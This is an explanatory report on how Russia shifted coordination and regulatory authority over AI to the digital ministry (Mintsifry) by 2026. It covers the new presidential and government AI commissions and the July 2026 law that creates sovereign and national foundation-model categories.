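# The Russian digital ministry's new powers over artificial intelligence in 2026

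## How Russia divided responsibility for AI before 2026

Before 2026 several Russian ministries and two security agencies shared AI policy, and none of them could write rules for the whole field. In November 2026 the government gave the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media a larger role. CNews reported in *Минцифры получит полномочия координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026) that the cabinet would consider a draft on 3 November under which the ministry would handle the "detailed coordination" of AI adoption. According to ComNews' *Минцифры получило новые полномочия в сфере ИИ* (2026), the government had issued Resolution No. 1461 by 10 November, and the powers it grants concern large foundation models, which are general-purpose AI programs that serve as a base for other software.

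Russians usually call the ministry Mintsifry, a contraction of "ministry" and the word for digits. It succeeded the communications ministry and took its present name in 2018. It is responsible for telecoms, post, the media, the software industry and the state's online services. Maksut Shadayev has led it since 2020.

### The chain of command and its legal acts

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, is not a member of the cabinet but directs it. He sets policy by decree and approves lists of instructions with deadlines. *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023), which followed an AI conference in November 2022, gave the government until 15 April 2023 to require businesses that receive federal subsidies to use modern technology, including AI.

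The prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, heads the government and signs its acts. Each deputy prime minister under him oversees a portfolio that can span several ministries, and officials call the deputy who oversees a spending project its "curator". The Federal Security Service (FSB), however, answers to the president. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which sets requirements for protecting information, belongs to the Defence Ministry, which the president also directs. When a prime minister reassigns AI work among the civilian ministries, it therefore has little effect on these two agencies.

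A federal law needs the approval of parliament and the president's signature, and it can create rights and duties for anyone in the country. Government acts rank below laws and decrees and take two forms. A resolution (*postanovlenie*) sets general rules that hold until the government changes them. An order (*rasporyazhenie*), whose number ends in "-r", deals with a particular matter, such as approving a plan, releasing money or assigning a task to a body. Under the federal constitutional law on the government, only resolutions can set general rules. The government's commission on digital development, for instance, operates under Resolution No. 1065 of September 2018, *О Правительственной комиссии по цифровому развитию* (2018), which has the commission's statute attached.

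Ministries have statutes of the same kind. Mintsifry's, in Resolution No. 418 of 2 June 2008, lists the subjects on which the ministry may make policy and issue rules, along with its other functions. The list matters because a presidential decree of March 2004 on the structure of the executive lets a federal ministry make policy and binding rules only in the sphere that the president and the government have set for it. Any rule that affects the rights of people or organisations outside the ministry must be registered with the Justice Ministry, whose lawyers check whether the issuing ministry had the authority to make it. Rival ministries can challenge that authority well before then.

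A new federal law does not always close such a gap, because laws often let the government decide which ministry will carry them out. Mintsifry's press office told ComNews that the November resolution brought the ministry's statute into line with the AI law of July 2026. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026), it had already given a similar reason for an earlier draft and said it also wanted a single approach to AI in public administration.

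### The 2019 strategy and the economy ministry's lead

Russia's national AI policy effectively began on 10 October 2019, when Putin signed Decree No. 490, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019). The decree approved a National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 and gave the government until 15 December 2019 to draw up a federal project (a spending programme with targets) called "Artificial Intelligence". The strategy defines AI broadly, as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and gets results on specific tasks at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. It covers research, software, data, hardware, staff and regulation. It calls for the necessary legal conditions to be in place by 2024 and a flexible system of rules by 2030, but warns that too much regulation could considerably slow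 development and adoption.

Its chapter on implementation does not name a lead ministry. Point 53 assigns coordination to the government commission on digital development, which includes many departments. Point 54 provides for an association of companies to coordinate business and scientific organisations. Point 56 lists coordination again, this time as a task of the government as a whole, along with writing an action plan and monitoring results. The arrangement provided for coordination but did not specify who would do the daily work.

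The Ministry of Economic Development did most of the work on AI. In the month of the decree, one of its deputy ministers, Oksana Tarasenko, gave a presentation on the subject to an expert panel (Tarasenko (2019), in *Искусственный интеллект*). In August 2020 the commission's presidium approved the project's founding document, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект" национальной программы "Цифровая экономика Российской Федерации"* (2020). It set the project's term from January 2021 to December 2024 and named Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko as curator, Tarasenko as head, and Rustam Tikhonov, director of the economy ministry's department of strategic development and innovation, as administrator.

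The passport shows how the economy ministry led other ministries that it could not command. The science ministry had to send the government a yearly report on AI research and another on AI teaching in universities. The education ministry had to do the same for schools. The economy ministry had to agree to each report before it was sent. A centre of expertise, funded by the project, was to monitor both the project and the strategy and report to the economy ministry every year. The passport also set a target of having half of all federal executive bodies adopting AI and preparing datasets in 2021, and all of them from 2022.

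Responsibility for regulation also went to the economy ministry. On 19 August 2020 Mishustin signed Order No. 2129-r, which approved the *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), a statement of how Russian law should treat AI and robotics up to 2024. Interested ministries had three months to send the economy ministry proposals for carrying it out. The *Концепция* acknowledged that Russia had no special legislation on AI. It said the law should mainly encourage the technology and restrict it only where it carried an objectively high risk of harm, and that the mere use of an AI system should not be a ground for restricting anyone. For the near term it recommended experimental legal regimes, in which companies can test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. It also recommended refining liability rules gradually,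 without radical change.

The order's second point directs federal bodies to follow the concept when they make policy and rules "in the established spheres of activity". Each ministry was therefore to apply the concept within the field it already had, and none was given AI as a new field.

By late 2022 the economy ministry was funding AI startups and reviewing uses of AI sector by sector. Its minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, said that almost 300 AI startups had received more than 1.6 billion roubles in grants between January and November, as AK&M reported in *For 11 months, 300 AI startups received state support* (2022). Over three months his officials had reviewed more than 250 uses of AI with the finance ministry, sector departments and large companies, and selected 70. Legal work had progressed much less. *Государственное управление и регуляторное пространство в сфере искусственного интеллекта*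 (2022), a law-journal article, found that strategies, plans and technical standards were more or less complete, "at least purely formally", but that binding regulation of AI was still missing.

### What the other ministries and agencies held

Several government bodies shared responsibility for AI, according to Antipov (2026), *Минцифры готовят роль главного регулятора ИИ в России*, an article on the security news site SecurityLab that draws on a report by the business outlet RBC. The economy ministry oversaw the roadmaps for "cross-cutting" digital technologies, those with uses in every sector, and helped prepare the regulation concept. The science ministry was responsible for education standards in computing and AI. FSTEC and the FSB handled the protection of critical information infrastructure where organisations introduced AI into it. Mintsifry's coordinating functions came from running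 state platforms.

The 2020 passport set out a programme for the science ministry of at least ten new bachelor's degrees and forty master's degrees in AI, with courses reaching at least 50 regional universities. In December 2021 a government order, *Об утверждении стратегического направления в области цифровой трансформации науки и высшего образования* (2021), also made the ministry responsible for the digital transformation of science and higher education. The ministry had research targets too, and it reported in *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* that Russian researchers published 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024, against a plan of 90. These figures measure academic output and give little indication of whether anyone was using the research.

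Critical information infrastructure means the computer systems of banks, power companies, hospitals, railways and similar organisations, whose failure would do wide damage. An AI product used in such a system must meet the security agencies' requirements, regardless of the economy ministry's view. The federal project also had a security strand. Its passport assigned the Academy of Cryptography, a state research body, to build a scientific base for secure AI in government information systems. The academy was to carry out one study in 2021 and five in each of the next three years, and to draw up information-security requirements for systems that use AI.

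Mintsifry's share of the responsibility grew out of its work on the state's data infrastructure. It operated GosTech, the state's shared cloud platform for building government digital services, and the common platform of the National Data Management System, through which state bodies keep and exchange their data. Developers need data to train models, so the ministry also worked on opening government records to them. RUSSOFT's *Russian AI developers to be granted access to government datasets* describes the ministry's draft roadmap for 2022–2024, which sorted datasets into public data, anonymised confidential data such as medical or tax records, and data containing state secrets. Special state operators would grant access to applicants who justified their request, and creating one dataset would cost at least a million roubles.

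*Распоряжение от 5 октября 2023 г. № 2715-р* (2023), a government order, gives a fair idea of Mintsifry's rank in these years. In it, Mishustin released money from the reserve fund for AI: 821 million roubles for grants to small companies and developers, 107.2 million for research centres, and 250 million, about a fifth of the total, for Mintsifry to produce and update ten datasets with commercial demand. The ministry had to check that it spent the money properly and report to the government and the economy ministry by 30 March 2024.

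In June 2022 the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, adopted a plan for a national AI centre attached to the government (НИУ ВШЭ's *Концепция Национального центра развития искусственного интеллекта при Правительстве Российской Федерации* (2022)). The centre would supply analysis, methods and organisational help for the 2019 strategy. In July 2023 a government instruction created a headquarters to check that officials were carrying out the president's and the government's AI instructions. Its members were the heads of digital transformation at federal bodies and people from business and academia, according to the page *Operational headquarters* on the National portal in the field of AI. The創creation of a separate body for these checks suggests that the coordination set up in 2019 was not working especially well.

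### The 2022 order and the review of drafts

Antipov reports that in 2022 the government made Mintsifry responsible for the "high-technology direction" called Artificial Intelligence. A high-technology direction is a tool of industrial policy, not a grant of authority over the field. The government picks a technology, agrees a roadmap for it with large companies and signs an agreement with them on who will do what. The commission's presidium approved the AI roadmap, the sixth, on 7 December 2022. RUSSOFT reported in *Russian Cabinet to agree AI development roadmap with business* (2023) that officials signed several agreements with companies on 29 December, and that Chernyshenko expected to sign the one on AI soon after the New Year holidays.

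The body responsible for such a direction oversees the roadmap, its deadlines and its partners. Companies outside the agreement have no obligations to that body. The government also assigned the responsibility by order, and orders do not make general rules. The assignment did not make AI a subject of regulation under Resolution No. 418. Antipov also concludes that the order gave the ministry no power to regulate the industry as a whole.

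The 2022 date is also doubtful. On 1 August 2024 the national AI centre announced that the prime minister had signed an order transferring responsibility for AI development to Mintsifry (DataGuidance's *Russia*), which seems unnecessary if the ministry had held the AI direction since 2022. The 2023 order on the reserve fund raises the same doubt, because its stated purpose was to develop the AI direction and it had Mintsifry reporting to the economy ministry. The most likely explanation is that a 2022 order was later amended. A Russian act keeps its original date and number when it is amended, so the order may well have named the economy ministry at first and Mintsifry only from the summer of 2024. If so, Mintsifry became formally responsible for the AI roadmap about two years later than the press account suggests.

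The government's rules of procedure also gave Mintsifry a role in AI policy. Departments that drafted an act on the development or use of AI had to send it to Mintsifry for review before it went further. Antipov describes this as a technical step that did not make the ministry a regulator. That seems right, because Mintsifry could comment on another department's draft, but the review gave it no right to propose a different act or issue its own. The procedure did let Mintsifry see AI proposals from across the government early, which was useful when it later wanted to write them itself.

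### The transfer from the economy ministry

The division of responsibility changed in 2024. In February Putin amended the 2019 strategy by Decree No. 124 (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*). After a government reshuffle in May, the digital portfolio passed from Chernyshenko to another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko. The order that the national AI centre announced on 1 August came a few weeks later. Antipov also dates the start of the transfer to 2024, when Mintsifry took over leadership of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" from the economy ministry.

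Other evidence supports that date. By about January 2025, the *National strategy* page of the National portal in the field of AI listed Grigorenko as the project's curator and Grigory Borisenko as its manager, the positions Chernyshenko and Tarasenko had held in 2020. By August 2025, Mintsifry had also drafted a new concept for regulating AI up to 2030. It was the successor to the 2020 concept, for which ministries had sent their proposals to the economy ministry. According to PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025), the draft contained principles for future laws but no specific regulatory initiatives. The principles included technological sovereignty, respect for human autonomy and a ban on causing harm to people. Much of this repeats the 2020 concept, but a different ministry was now responsible for the drafting.

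An unnamed source gave RBC a much later date for the move, saying that a significant part of the AI work had been with the economy ministry and had passed to Mintsifry "a few months ago", which, in an article of July 2026, means the winter or spring of that year. Antipov repeats this remark in the same text that gives 2024 as the beginning. Both may be true, because formal responsibility for the federal project changed hands in 2024 and the staff and routine business could have followed slowly, with much of it arriving only in 2026. But only one anonymous source supports the later date, whereas an announced order, a change of named managers and a draft concept all date from 2024 and 2025, so 2024 is the better date for the transfer of leadership.

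By the end of 2025, Mintsifry led the main spending programme and was drafting the principles of future AI law, but its statute still gave it no general authority over AI. The economy ministry had kept responsibility for AI research. Slides among the papers of a 2026 conference, Минэкономразвития России's *Координация научной повестки в области ИИ в России*, describe the ministry as coordinator of the national research agenda in AI, with 13 leading research centres and a role in international scientific cooperation. The slides carry the name of the department that administered the federal project in 2020.

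## New coordinating bodies above the ministry, January to June 2026

In the first half of 2026 Putin and Mishustin set up commissions above Mintsifry and the other ministries that worked on AI. The process had begun on 19 November 2025 at AI Journey, a yearly conference in Moscow, where Putin told the government and his own staff, the presidential administration, to create a "headquarters" to run the AI field.

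### Why Putin asked for a headquarters

Putin called for a national AI task force partly to protect Russia's sovereignty. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reported for Reuters that Putin considered home-grown generative models vital to preserving sovereignty, because large language models spread information and can influence the views of whole nations. Putin also had economic aims, which the Moscow law firm KKMP summarised in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). He wanted all key industries to use AI products by 2030, with AI assistants and agents used in most management and production processes. The national strategy aims for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by the same year.

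According to KKMP, Putin complained that the government's existing analytical centre, formally under Mintsifry, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. In Russian official usage, "administrative resources" means the power to make other offices act. The headquarters was supposed to set tasks, get them done and check the result.

It is not certain which centre he meant, but the most likely candidate is the AI Development Center, which the government decided to create in June 2025. It was meant to identify and spread successful AI products, supply methods, and align the work of the state, business and the regions. However, www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025) describes it as a project office at the government's Analytical Center, coordinated by Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko, and does not mention Mintsifry.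 Putin may have said "formally" because the centre belonged to the ministry on paper and to Grigorenko in practice. If so, even a deputy prime minister's backing had not given it enough weight, and moving it to a different ministry would not have helped much.

Putin's formal instructions followed on 3 January 2026 in a list numbered Pr-22, which required the government to draw up a national plan for adopting AI in 2027–2030, both federally and in each region. The presidential commission on AI also resulted from his instructions after the conference, according to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026). In his speech, Putin had also told the government, ministries and agencies to provide full information in March 2026 on how the economy, social services and the regions were using AI. He wanted the pace of adoption to become the most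 important indicator in the yearly rating of the regions' digital transformation.

### The presidential commission

Putin created the commission by a decree published on 26 February 2026. The decree, quoted in TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, requires the commission to coordinate federal bodies, the Bank of Russia, regional authorities and other organisations that develop or introduce AI. The commission must also work out measures for Russia's "technological leadership", covering foundation models, computing capacity, the electronic components for it and the electricity to run it. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reported that the commission must also analyse the main risks and threats from AI and coordinate the response to them.

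The co-chairs were Grigorenko, for the government, and Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration. According to Meduza, the other members included the defence minister Andrei Belousov, the FSB director Alexander Bortnikov, the finance minister Anton Siluanov, Reshetnikov from the economy ministry and Shadayev from Mintsifry. The two members from business were German Gref, head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a developer of AI models, and Tigran Khudaverdyan of the internet company Yandex. Shadayev therefore had the same standing as Reshetnikov, whose ministry had led AI policy before Mintsifry did. Bortnikov and Belousov matter more to the body's design, because a body under the prime minister could have invited them but would have had trouble overruling them.

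It is less clear whether the commission can give orders. TASS and Meduza report that its tasks are to coordinate, analyse and develop measures, and none of these tasks gives it the right to command a ministry. Proposals from Russian presidential commissions normally become binding when the president issues a decree or an instruction. Having Oreshkin as co-chair made that easier to obtain.

The commission first met on 15 May, eleven weeks after the decree. According to the Kremlin, members discussed international cooperation and how to sell Russian AI abroad, took some practical decisions on both, and reviewed progress on the national plan. They scheduled the next meeting for June but held it on 15 July, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Tatyana Kim, head of the online marketplace Wildberries, attended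 the July meeting.

On 10 April, Putin held a Kremlin meeting with officials and leading IT companies on speeding up AI adoption, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). He demanded that Russian developers handle the full cycle of building and training foundation models themselves. Agencies were also to replace paper reports with public demonstrations of their algorithms, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). If officials carry that out, the demonstrations would be a harder test than paper reports, because an audience can see whether a program works.

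### The government's AI subcommission

On 6 March, a week after the decree, Mishustin signed Order No. 435-r, which approved the members of a Subcommission on the Development and Implementation of AI Technologies under Grigorenko. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* describes it as an "internal government headquarters" that does mainly operational work, and the presidential commission above it as the "unified headquarters".

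The members include the ministers of industry, education, agriculture, health, economic development, science and energy, along with Shadayev and the governor of Moscow Region, Andrei Vorobyov. The finance, justice and defence ministries, the FSB and the Moscow city government sent representatives. KKMP names no company executives. The subcommission coordinates the use of AI in the economy, social services and public administration, and chooses priority areas. It also develops criteria for Russian AI models, plans data centres for AI and designs state support for the industry. In June *Vedomosti* reported, in *АНО «Цифровая экономика» запустит рабочую группу по господдержке ИИ* (2026), that a working group on support measures would form within the subcommission. The group would be based at Digital Economy, a non-profit through which large companies deal with the government on digital policy,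 and would give business a way into the subcommission's work without seats on it.

The subcommission is part of the government commission on digital development, to which the 2019 strategy had assigned coordination. The prime minister chairs the full commission. The deputy prime minister for digital affairs chairs its presidium, a smaller group that meets at least once a month, with the digital minister as deputy chair. The presidium decides by majority vote, and the chair breaks ties. Under the 2022 edition of Resolution No. 1065, the presidium's decisions bind every federal and regional executive body represented in the commission. That edition predates the AI subcommission, and it does not make the decisions of the only subcommission that existed then, on public services, binding in the same way.

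It is therefore unclear whether the AI subcommission could bind a ministry by its own vote. This may not have mattered much in practice, because Grigorenko, as deputy prime minister for digital affairs, was entitled to chair the presidium and could have a disputed decision adopted there in binding form. He also headed the Government Staff, which prepares cabinet business and services the commission, so few officials were better placed to get ministers to respond.

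The arrangement depended so heavily on one person that any change of personnel could disrupt it. After the cabinet reshuffle of October 2026, Chernyshenko replaced Grigorenko as head of the subcommission and chair of the presidium, according to Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026). He also replaced Grigorenko as co-chair of the presidential commission, according to the broadcaster Vesti's *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко* (2026).

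An economy ministry notice, summarised in CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, had announced an earlier AI subcommission with Reshetnikov and Gref as co-chairs. Under that arrangement, a minister would have had to coordinate his equals. In 2026 a deputy prime minister took the chair and Reshetnikov became an ordinary member, which fits Putin's complaint about weight.

### How the regions connect to Moscow

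The third tier is regional. In the February decree, Putin told regional leaders to set up similar commissions by 1 June 2026. According to KKMP, these commissions coordinate adoption locally, collect proposals and send them to the federal level. By November there were 89, each under the head of its region, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*. Russia counts 89 regions, including the Ukrainian territories it has annexed, so every region had complied, at least formally.

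The regions also had a second channel for their proposals, the State Council's commission on the data economy, which Vorobyov chairs. The State Council is an advisory body in which the president meets the governors. In February Grigorenko said the commission could become a "single point" for collecting the regions' experience and passing it to the central AI headquarters, according to Business Magazine's *Russian regions to increase exchange of AI implementation experience* (2026). It would also gather the regions' comments on the AI bill then in preparation. It is not clear how this role fits with that of the new regional commissions, whose job is also to send proposals upward. Vorobyov is the most visible link, since he sits on the subcommission and attended the presidential commission's July meeting.

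The requests made at the State Council commission's meeting on 6 February suggest what the regions lacked. Vorobyov proposed standards of AI "maturity" for each industry and, for each area of public services, a register of effective AI products that regions would have to introduce. He also wanted clear rules on where regions could use open-source software and where they had to use sovereign products, meaning those built entirely in Russia. According to Russia's Institute of the Information Society (IIS), many regions were renting space in data centres, and the meeting heard a proposal for federal co-financing of new ones. Most of these requests require money or written rules, and a regional coordinating commission can supply little of either.

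Giving orders to the regions is simpler. In November Chernyshenko set a one-week deadline for detailed work plans from regions that had completed less than 70% of their digital transformation programmes, Агентство «Москва» reported. He could do this as deputy prime minister and did not need a system of AI commissions.

### One ministry's path through the structure

If the health ministry wanted public hospitals to use a program that looks for tumours in scans, it would need a target, permission to use the program and someone to check the results.

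The target is the best documented part. The government set nearly 200 AI adoption targets for 2026, covering 13 sectors and 20 federal executive bodies, according to IIS (2026). By September the subcommission was reviewing the next set. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Григоренко: Национальный план по ИИ задает подход к внедрению технологии в РФ* (2026) describes this next set, which covers 2027–2030 and specifies the areas of use, the values to reach and the officials responsible. The health minister, Mikhail Murashko, sits on the subcommission and would presumably propose a figure there for others to question. It is uncertain whether the subcommission's agreement is enough, or whether the presidium or the full cabinet must also approve the figure.

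Approval of the program itself is much harder to trace. None of the new bodies is clearly responsible for licensing individual products. The subcommission's criteria for Russian models could determine which products qualify, and the presidium can approve guidance on how agencies build, launch and run state information systems. Hospital systems can count as critical information infrastructure, which would also involve FSTEC and the FSB. If the developer had built the program on a foreign open-source model, the health ministry would have faced the question Vorobyov raised in February, which has no general answer yet.

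IIS reported from a State Council commission meeting on 24 June that agencies enter data in a federal information system for coordinating the state's IT work as they complete each milestone, and that the government's Analytical Center and a centre of expertise verify the entries. The centre of expertise is probably the one Mintsifry runs to review state IT projects, which would give the ministry a part in checking other agencies. Grigorenko said the monitoring ran in real time.

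This procedure can confirm that the health ministry has reported truthfully, but it may not show whether the program is useful. Hospitals could install it and the ministry could record the milestone even if radiologists ignored it. Officials seem to have seen the problem, because the indicators for 2027–2030 are meant to measure results in each industry and region as well as the number of pilots and products. A deputy prime minister can demand an explanation from a ministry that misses its target, but it is unclear whether any fixed penalty applies.

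### The case for coordination and the risk of overlap

The practical case for a body above the ministries is strong. A large AI model needs data centres, chips and a great deal of electricity, and different ministers are responsible for these, none of whom can command the others. Other ministries oversee hospitals, schools and farms. If Mintsifry asks the energy ministry to give data centres priority on the grid, the energy minister can refuse, but a deputy prime minister can settle the dispute in one meeting. The security agencies also sit on both commissions, so they should raise their objections early, before a ministry has bought a system it cannot use.

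The mandates overlap, however. The presidential commission and the subcommission both coordinate adoption across federal bodies and deal with models and computing capacity. Mintsifry's federal project and the AI Development Center covered some of the same ground. Grigorenko headed both commissions, which limited the risk of conflicting instructions but did not reduce the number of bodies to which a ministry might have to report.

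The economy ministry's research work is an example of unfinished coordination. In its slides, the ministry cites separate points of Pr-22, on using research results and on bilateral cooperation, as a basis for this work, so the list that led to a headquarters also supported a programme outside Mintsifry. The ministry complains that the research is being slowed by initiatives for compulsory certification of every AI model and by a 70-day approval procedure for foreigners who join Russian AI research. It also lists a shortage of computing power and the lack of Russian chips. A headquarters should settle this kind of dispute between research and control, and the dispute's persistence in 2026 suggests that the new bodies still had work to do.

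The government had tried one coordinating body after another since 2019, which is also a reason for caution. The 2026 bodies had more senior members than most of the earlier ones, which may be enough to make a difference. But the presidential commission met twice in its first five months, too rarely to manage AI adoption from week to week.

Each ministry still had to find uses for AI in its own sector, pay for them and report on them. Mintsifry also had to run the federal project and draft legislation. The commissions could agree on criteria for a Russian model, but someone had to turn those criteria into rules that companies could understand and courts could apply. Mintsifry was the obvious candidate, but its statute did not yet give it that power.

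## The July 2026 law on support for AI

In July 2026 Russia adopted its first federal law devoted to AI, Law No. 243-FZ on support for the development of AI technologies. The law gave Mintsifry a role in AI policy that the ministry's statute did not yet mention. It is short and leaves most of the detail to later government rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), the law has 13 articles, and the first of those rules were expected in autumn 2026.

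### From the March draft to the signed law

Mintsifry wrote the first version, a draft law "on the foundations of state regulation" of AI. It published the draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to KKMP. The draft covered the whole AI market and gave separate duties to model developers, system operators, service owners and users. KKMP explained that a company that put its own interface or filters on someone else's model would be an operator, and would also be a service owner if it then opened the product to outside customers.

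The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews bills that affect the Civil Code, found that parts of the draft law contradicted the code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The drafters then removed a ban on cross-border AI solutions, a category of "trusted models", the rules on liability and the rules on copyright in works made by AI. They also narrowed a storage requirement. The earlier text would have required any AI service with more than 500,000 Russian users to keep user data and messages in Russia for six months, according to Chernovol's *ИИ закон писан* (2026), a commentary for the Gaidar Institute in Moscow. The final law requires storage in Russia only for models that seek a special Russian status.

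The new version reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). CNews reported that deputies approved it in all three readings within two days, with the second and third on 8 July. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 July. Putin signed it, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July. The two days of readings in the Duma left little room for public debate, so the government probably made the important changes internally between April and June.

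The Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework and said deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). Some of what the drafters removed could also return in a different bill. The law firm Firm.One, in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), listed the March draft among the federal laws still being worked on, although Denuo treats that draft as the original version of the law parliament had just passed.

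### When each part takes effect

Press reports gave two dates for when the law would take effect. Парламентская газета's *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) gave 1 March 2027 for most provisions. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) gave September 2026 for the main provisions.

Lawyers who worked from the signed text resolve most of the disagreement about when the law takes effect. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the general organisational provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The news agency ПРАЙМ reported that day, in *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026), that the definitions now applied. The rules on labelling, copyright in training and notices to users begin on 1 March 2027, as do the duties of developers. Pepeliaev Group's *The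 First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) gives the same date for the provisions that create the Russian model categories. The law was therefore in force from September 2026, but almost all of a company's obligations and potential benefits under it start in March 2027.

It is slightly less clear when the government's own powers take effect. Thotahewage and Tarasenko place them in March 2027 too, including the power to reserve certain uses for Russian models. Ministries could still draft the necessary rules earlier, and they had good reason to, because without those rules there would be no way to obtain the new status when the categories came into force.

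If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, an organisation there can keep using another large model until 1 September 2032, provided the model was already in use on 1 March 2027 and its data is processed and stored in Russia. A hospital that installs a foreign model in February 2027 could therefore have more than five years to replace it, while one that installs it in April could have no transition period.

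### What the law counts as AI

The law defines artificial intelligence much as the 2019 strategy did: technology that imitates human cognitive functions and matches or exceeds human results on specific tasks. Агентство «Москва» reported that these functions include a system's ability to improve itself, become more accurate by analysing new data and find solutions without a preset algorithm, and that the technology includes infrastructure, software and data-processing services. The law differs from the strategy in legal force. Rossiyskaya Gazeta noted that the basic terms were now in permanent law, whereas before they had applied only as part of an experiment.

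The broad definition has little practical effect, however, because the law regulates only large foundation models. To be one, a program must meet several conditions at once. It must

- perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable with human results or above it;
- use algorithms and learn from datasets, or have learned from them earlier;
- find patterns, supply information, make decisions or predict outcomes for goals that a person has set;
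- serve as a basis for creating and refining other software;
- contain at least one billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that its developers set by training it;
- be used for a large number of different tasks.

The parameter count is the only one of these conditions that anyone can check with certainty. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can hold a conversation and developers can build on it, but it falls outside the law solely because of its size, about 600 million parameters. YandexGPT 5 Lite, which Yandex released in 2025, has 8 billion, well above the minimum. The law's definition treats it the same as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 with 671 billion parameters, more than eighty times as many.

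The threshold of one billion parameters is low. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion and would meet it, though few people would call its answers comparable with human work. Denuo writes that the foundation models businesses use today start at about 3 billion. The threshold therefore excludes very few general-purpose products that a company would pay for, and whether a model qualifies usually depends on the other conditions. The most important is that the model must be useful for many tasks. The requirement of human-level performance is harder to apply because the definition sets no benchmark for it.

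Specialised AI is outside the law, whatever it does. Denuo gives recommendation systems, traditional machine learning and computer vision as examples. Chernovol gives a bank's program for assessing borrowers and a factory's program for spotting defective goods. A program that only looks for tumours in hospital scans would also be outside the law, unless its developer had built it on a general-purpose model. The Gaidar Institute, citing the research firm IDC, puts large foundation models at about 17.2% of the world AI market, so by that measure the law leaves out more than four-fifths of the market.

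Парламентская газета also wrote that the law does not affect open models, but the definition has no exception for programs with an open licence. Firm.One gives DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, as an example of a large foundation model. The newspaper may have meant that developers of open models have no duties unless they apply for Russian status, which is also true for developers of closed models.

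### Sovereign and national models

Article 6 creates two categories of Russian large foundation model, which Thotahewage and Tarasenko describe as new "but not the only possible" ones. A sovereign model is Russian at every stage of its life cycle. A national model is also made by a Russian company but may contain foreign parts under an open licence.

Both kinds share three requirements. The developer must be a Russian legal entity under Russian control. Users' requests must be processed, and the data stored, in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies. The model must also have official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A decree Putin issued in November 2022 lists such values, which include patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

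Control means the right to direct more than 50% of the votes in the company, according to Firm.One, Denuo and Pepeliaev Group. The controlling party can be the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship. Thotahewage and Tarasenko describe the threshold as 50% or more of the capital, which would allow a joint venture split equally with a foreign partner. An equal split probably would not qualify, because the three firms agree and describe the rule in more detail. Denuo notes that a foreign partner could still hold a minority stake.

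The developer of a sovereign model must determine all of the model's characteristics itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training and, according to Denuo, the matrix of initial coefficients from which training starts. The developer of a national model must control only its "essential characteristics", such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government will set the exact list. The rest can come from abroad, including a whole foundation model such as Alibaba's Qwen. This suits many Russian companies, which already build on open Chinese models. Neither category limits the data to Russian sources, which Chernovol considers important for maintaining the quality of Russian models.

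Even the best-known Russian products are difficult to categorize. Roman Kuznetsov, who spoke for Mintsifry in the Federation Council, gave Yandex's YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat as examples, one for each category, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta's wording leaves it unclear which he meant was sovereign. No model could hold either status in July, because the government had not yet decided how to grant it.

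### What the status brings

The law provides for financial, property, guarantee and informational support for developers of sovereign and national models, and leaves the government to set the amounts and terms. Firm.One also lists weaker measures, which allow developers to train their models, help write ethical rules, propose changes to state policy and insure themselves against losses or claims. Most companies could already do these things. The valuable forms of support are money, data and protected demand, which the law mostly authorises the government to provide.

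The government can set the terms on which developers train models on records from state information systems. This access could matter a good deal, because commercial rivals cannot easily get the records elsewhere. The law also settles a copyright question in developers' favour. They may train a sovereign or national model on a protected work without the owner's consent if they obtained their copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available with no technical barrier. This rule does not allow them to bypass a paywall. The law has no provision on payment, and Denuo assumes that the use is free.

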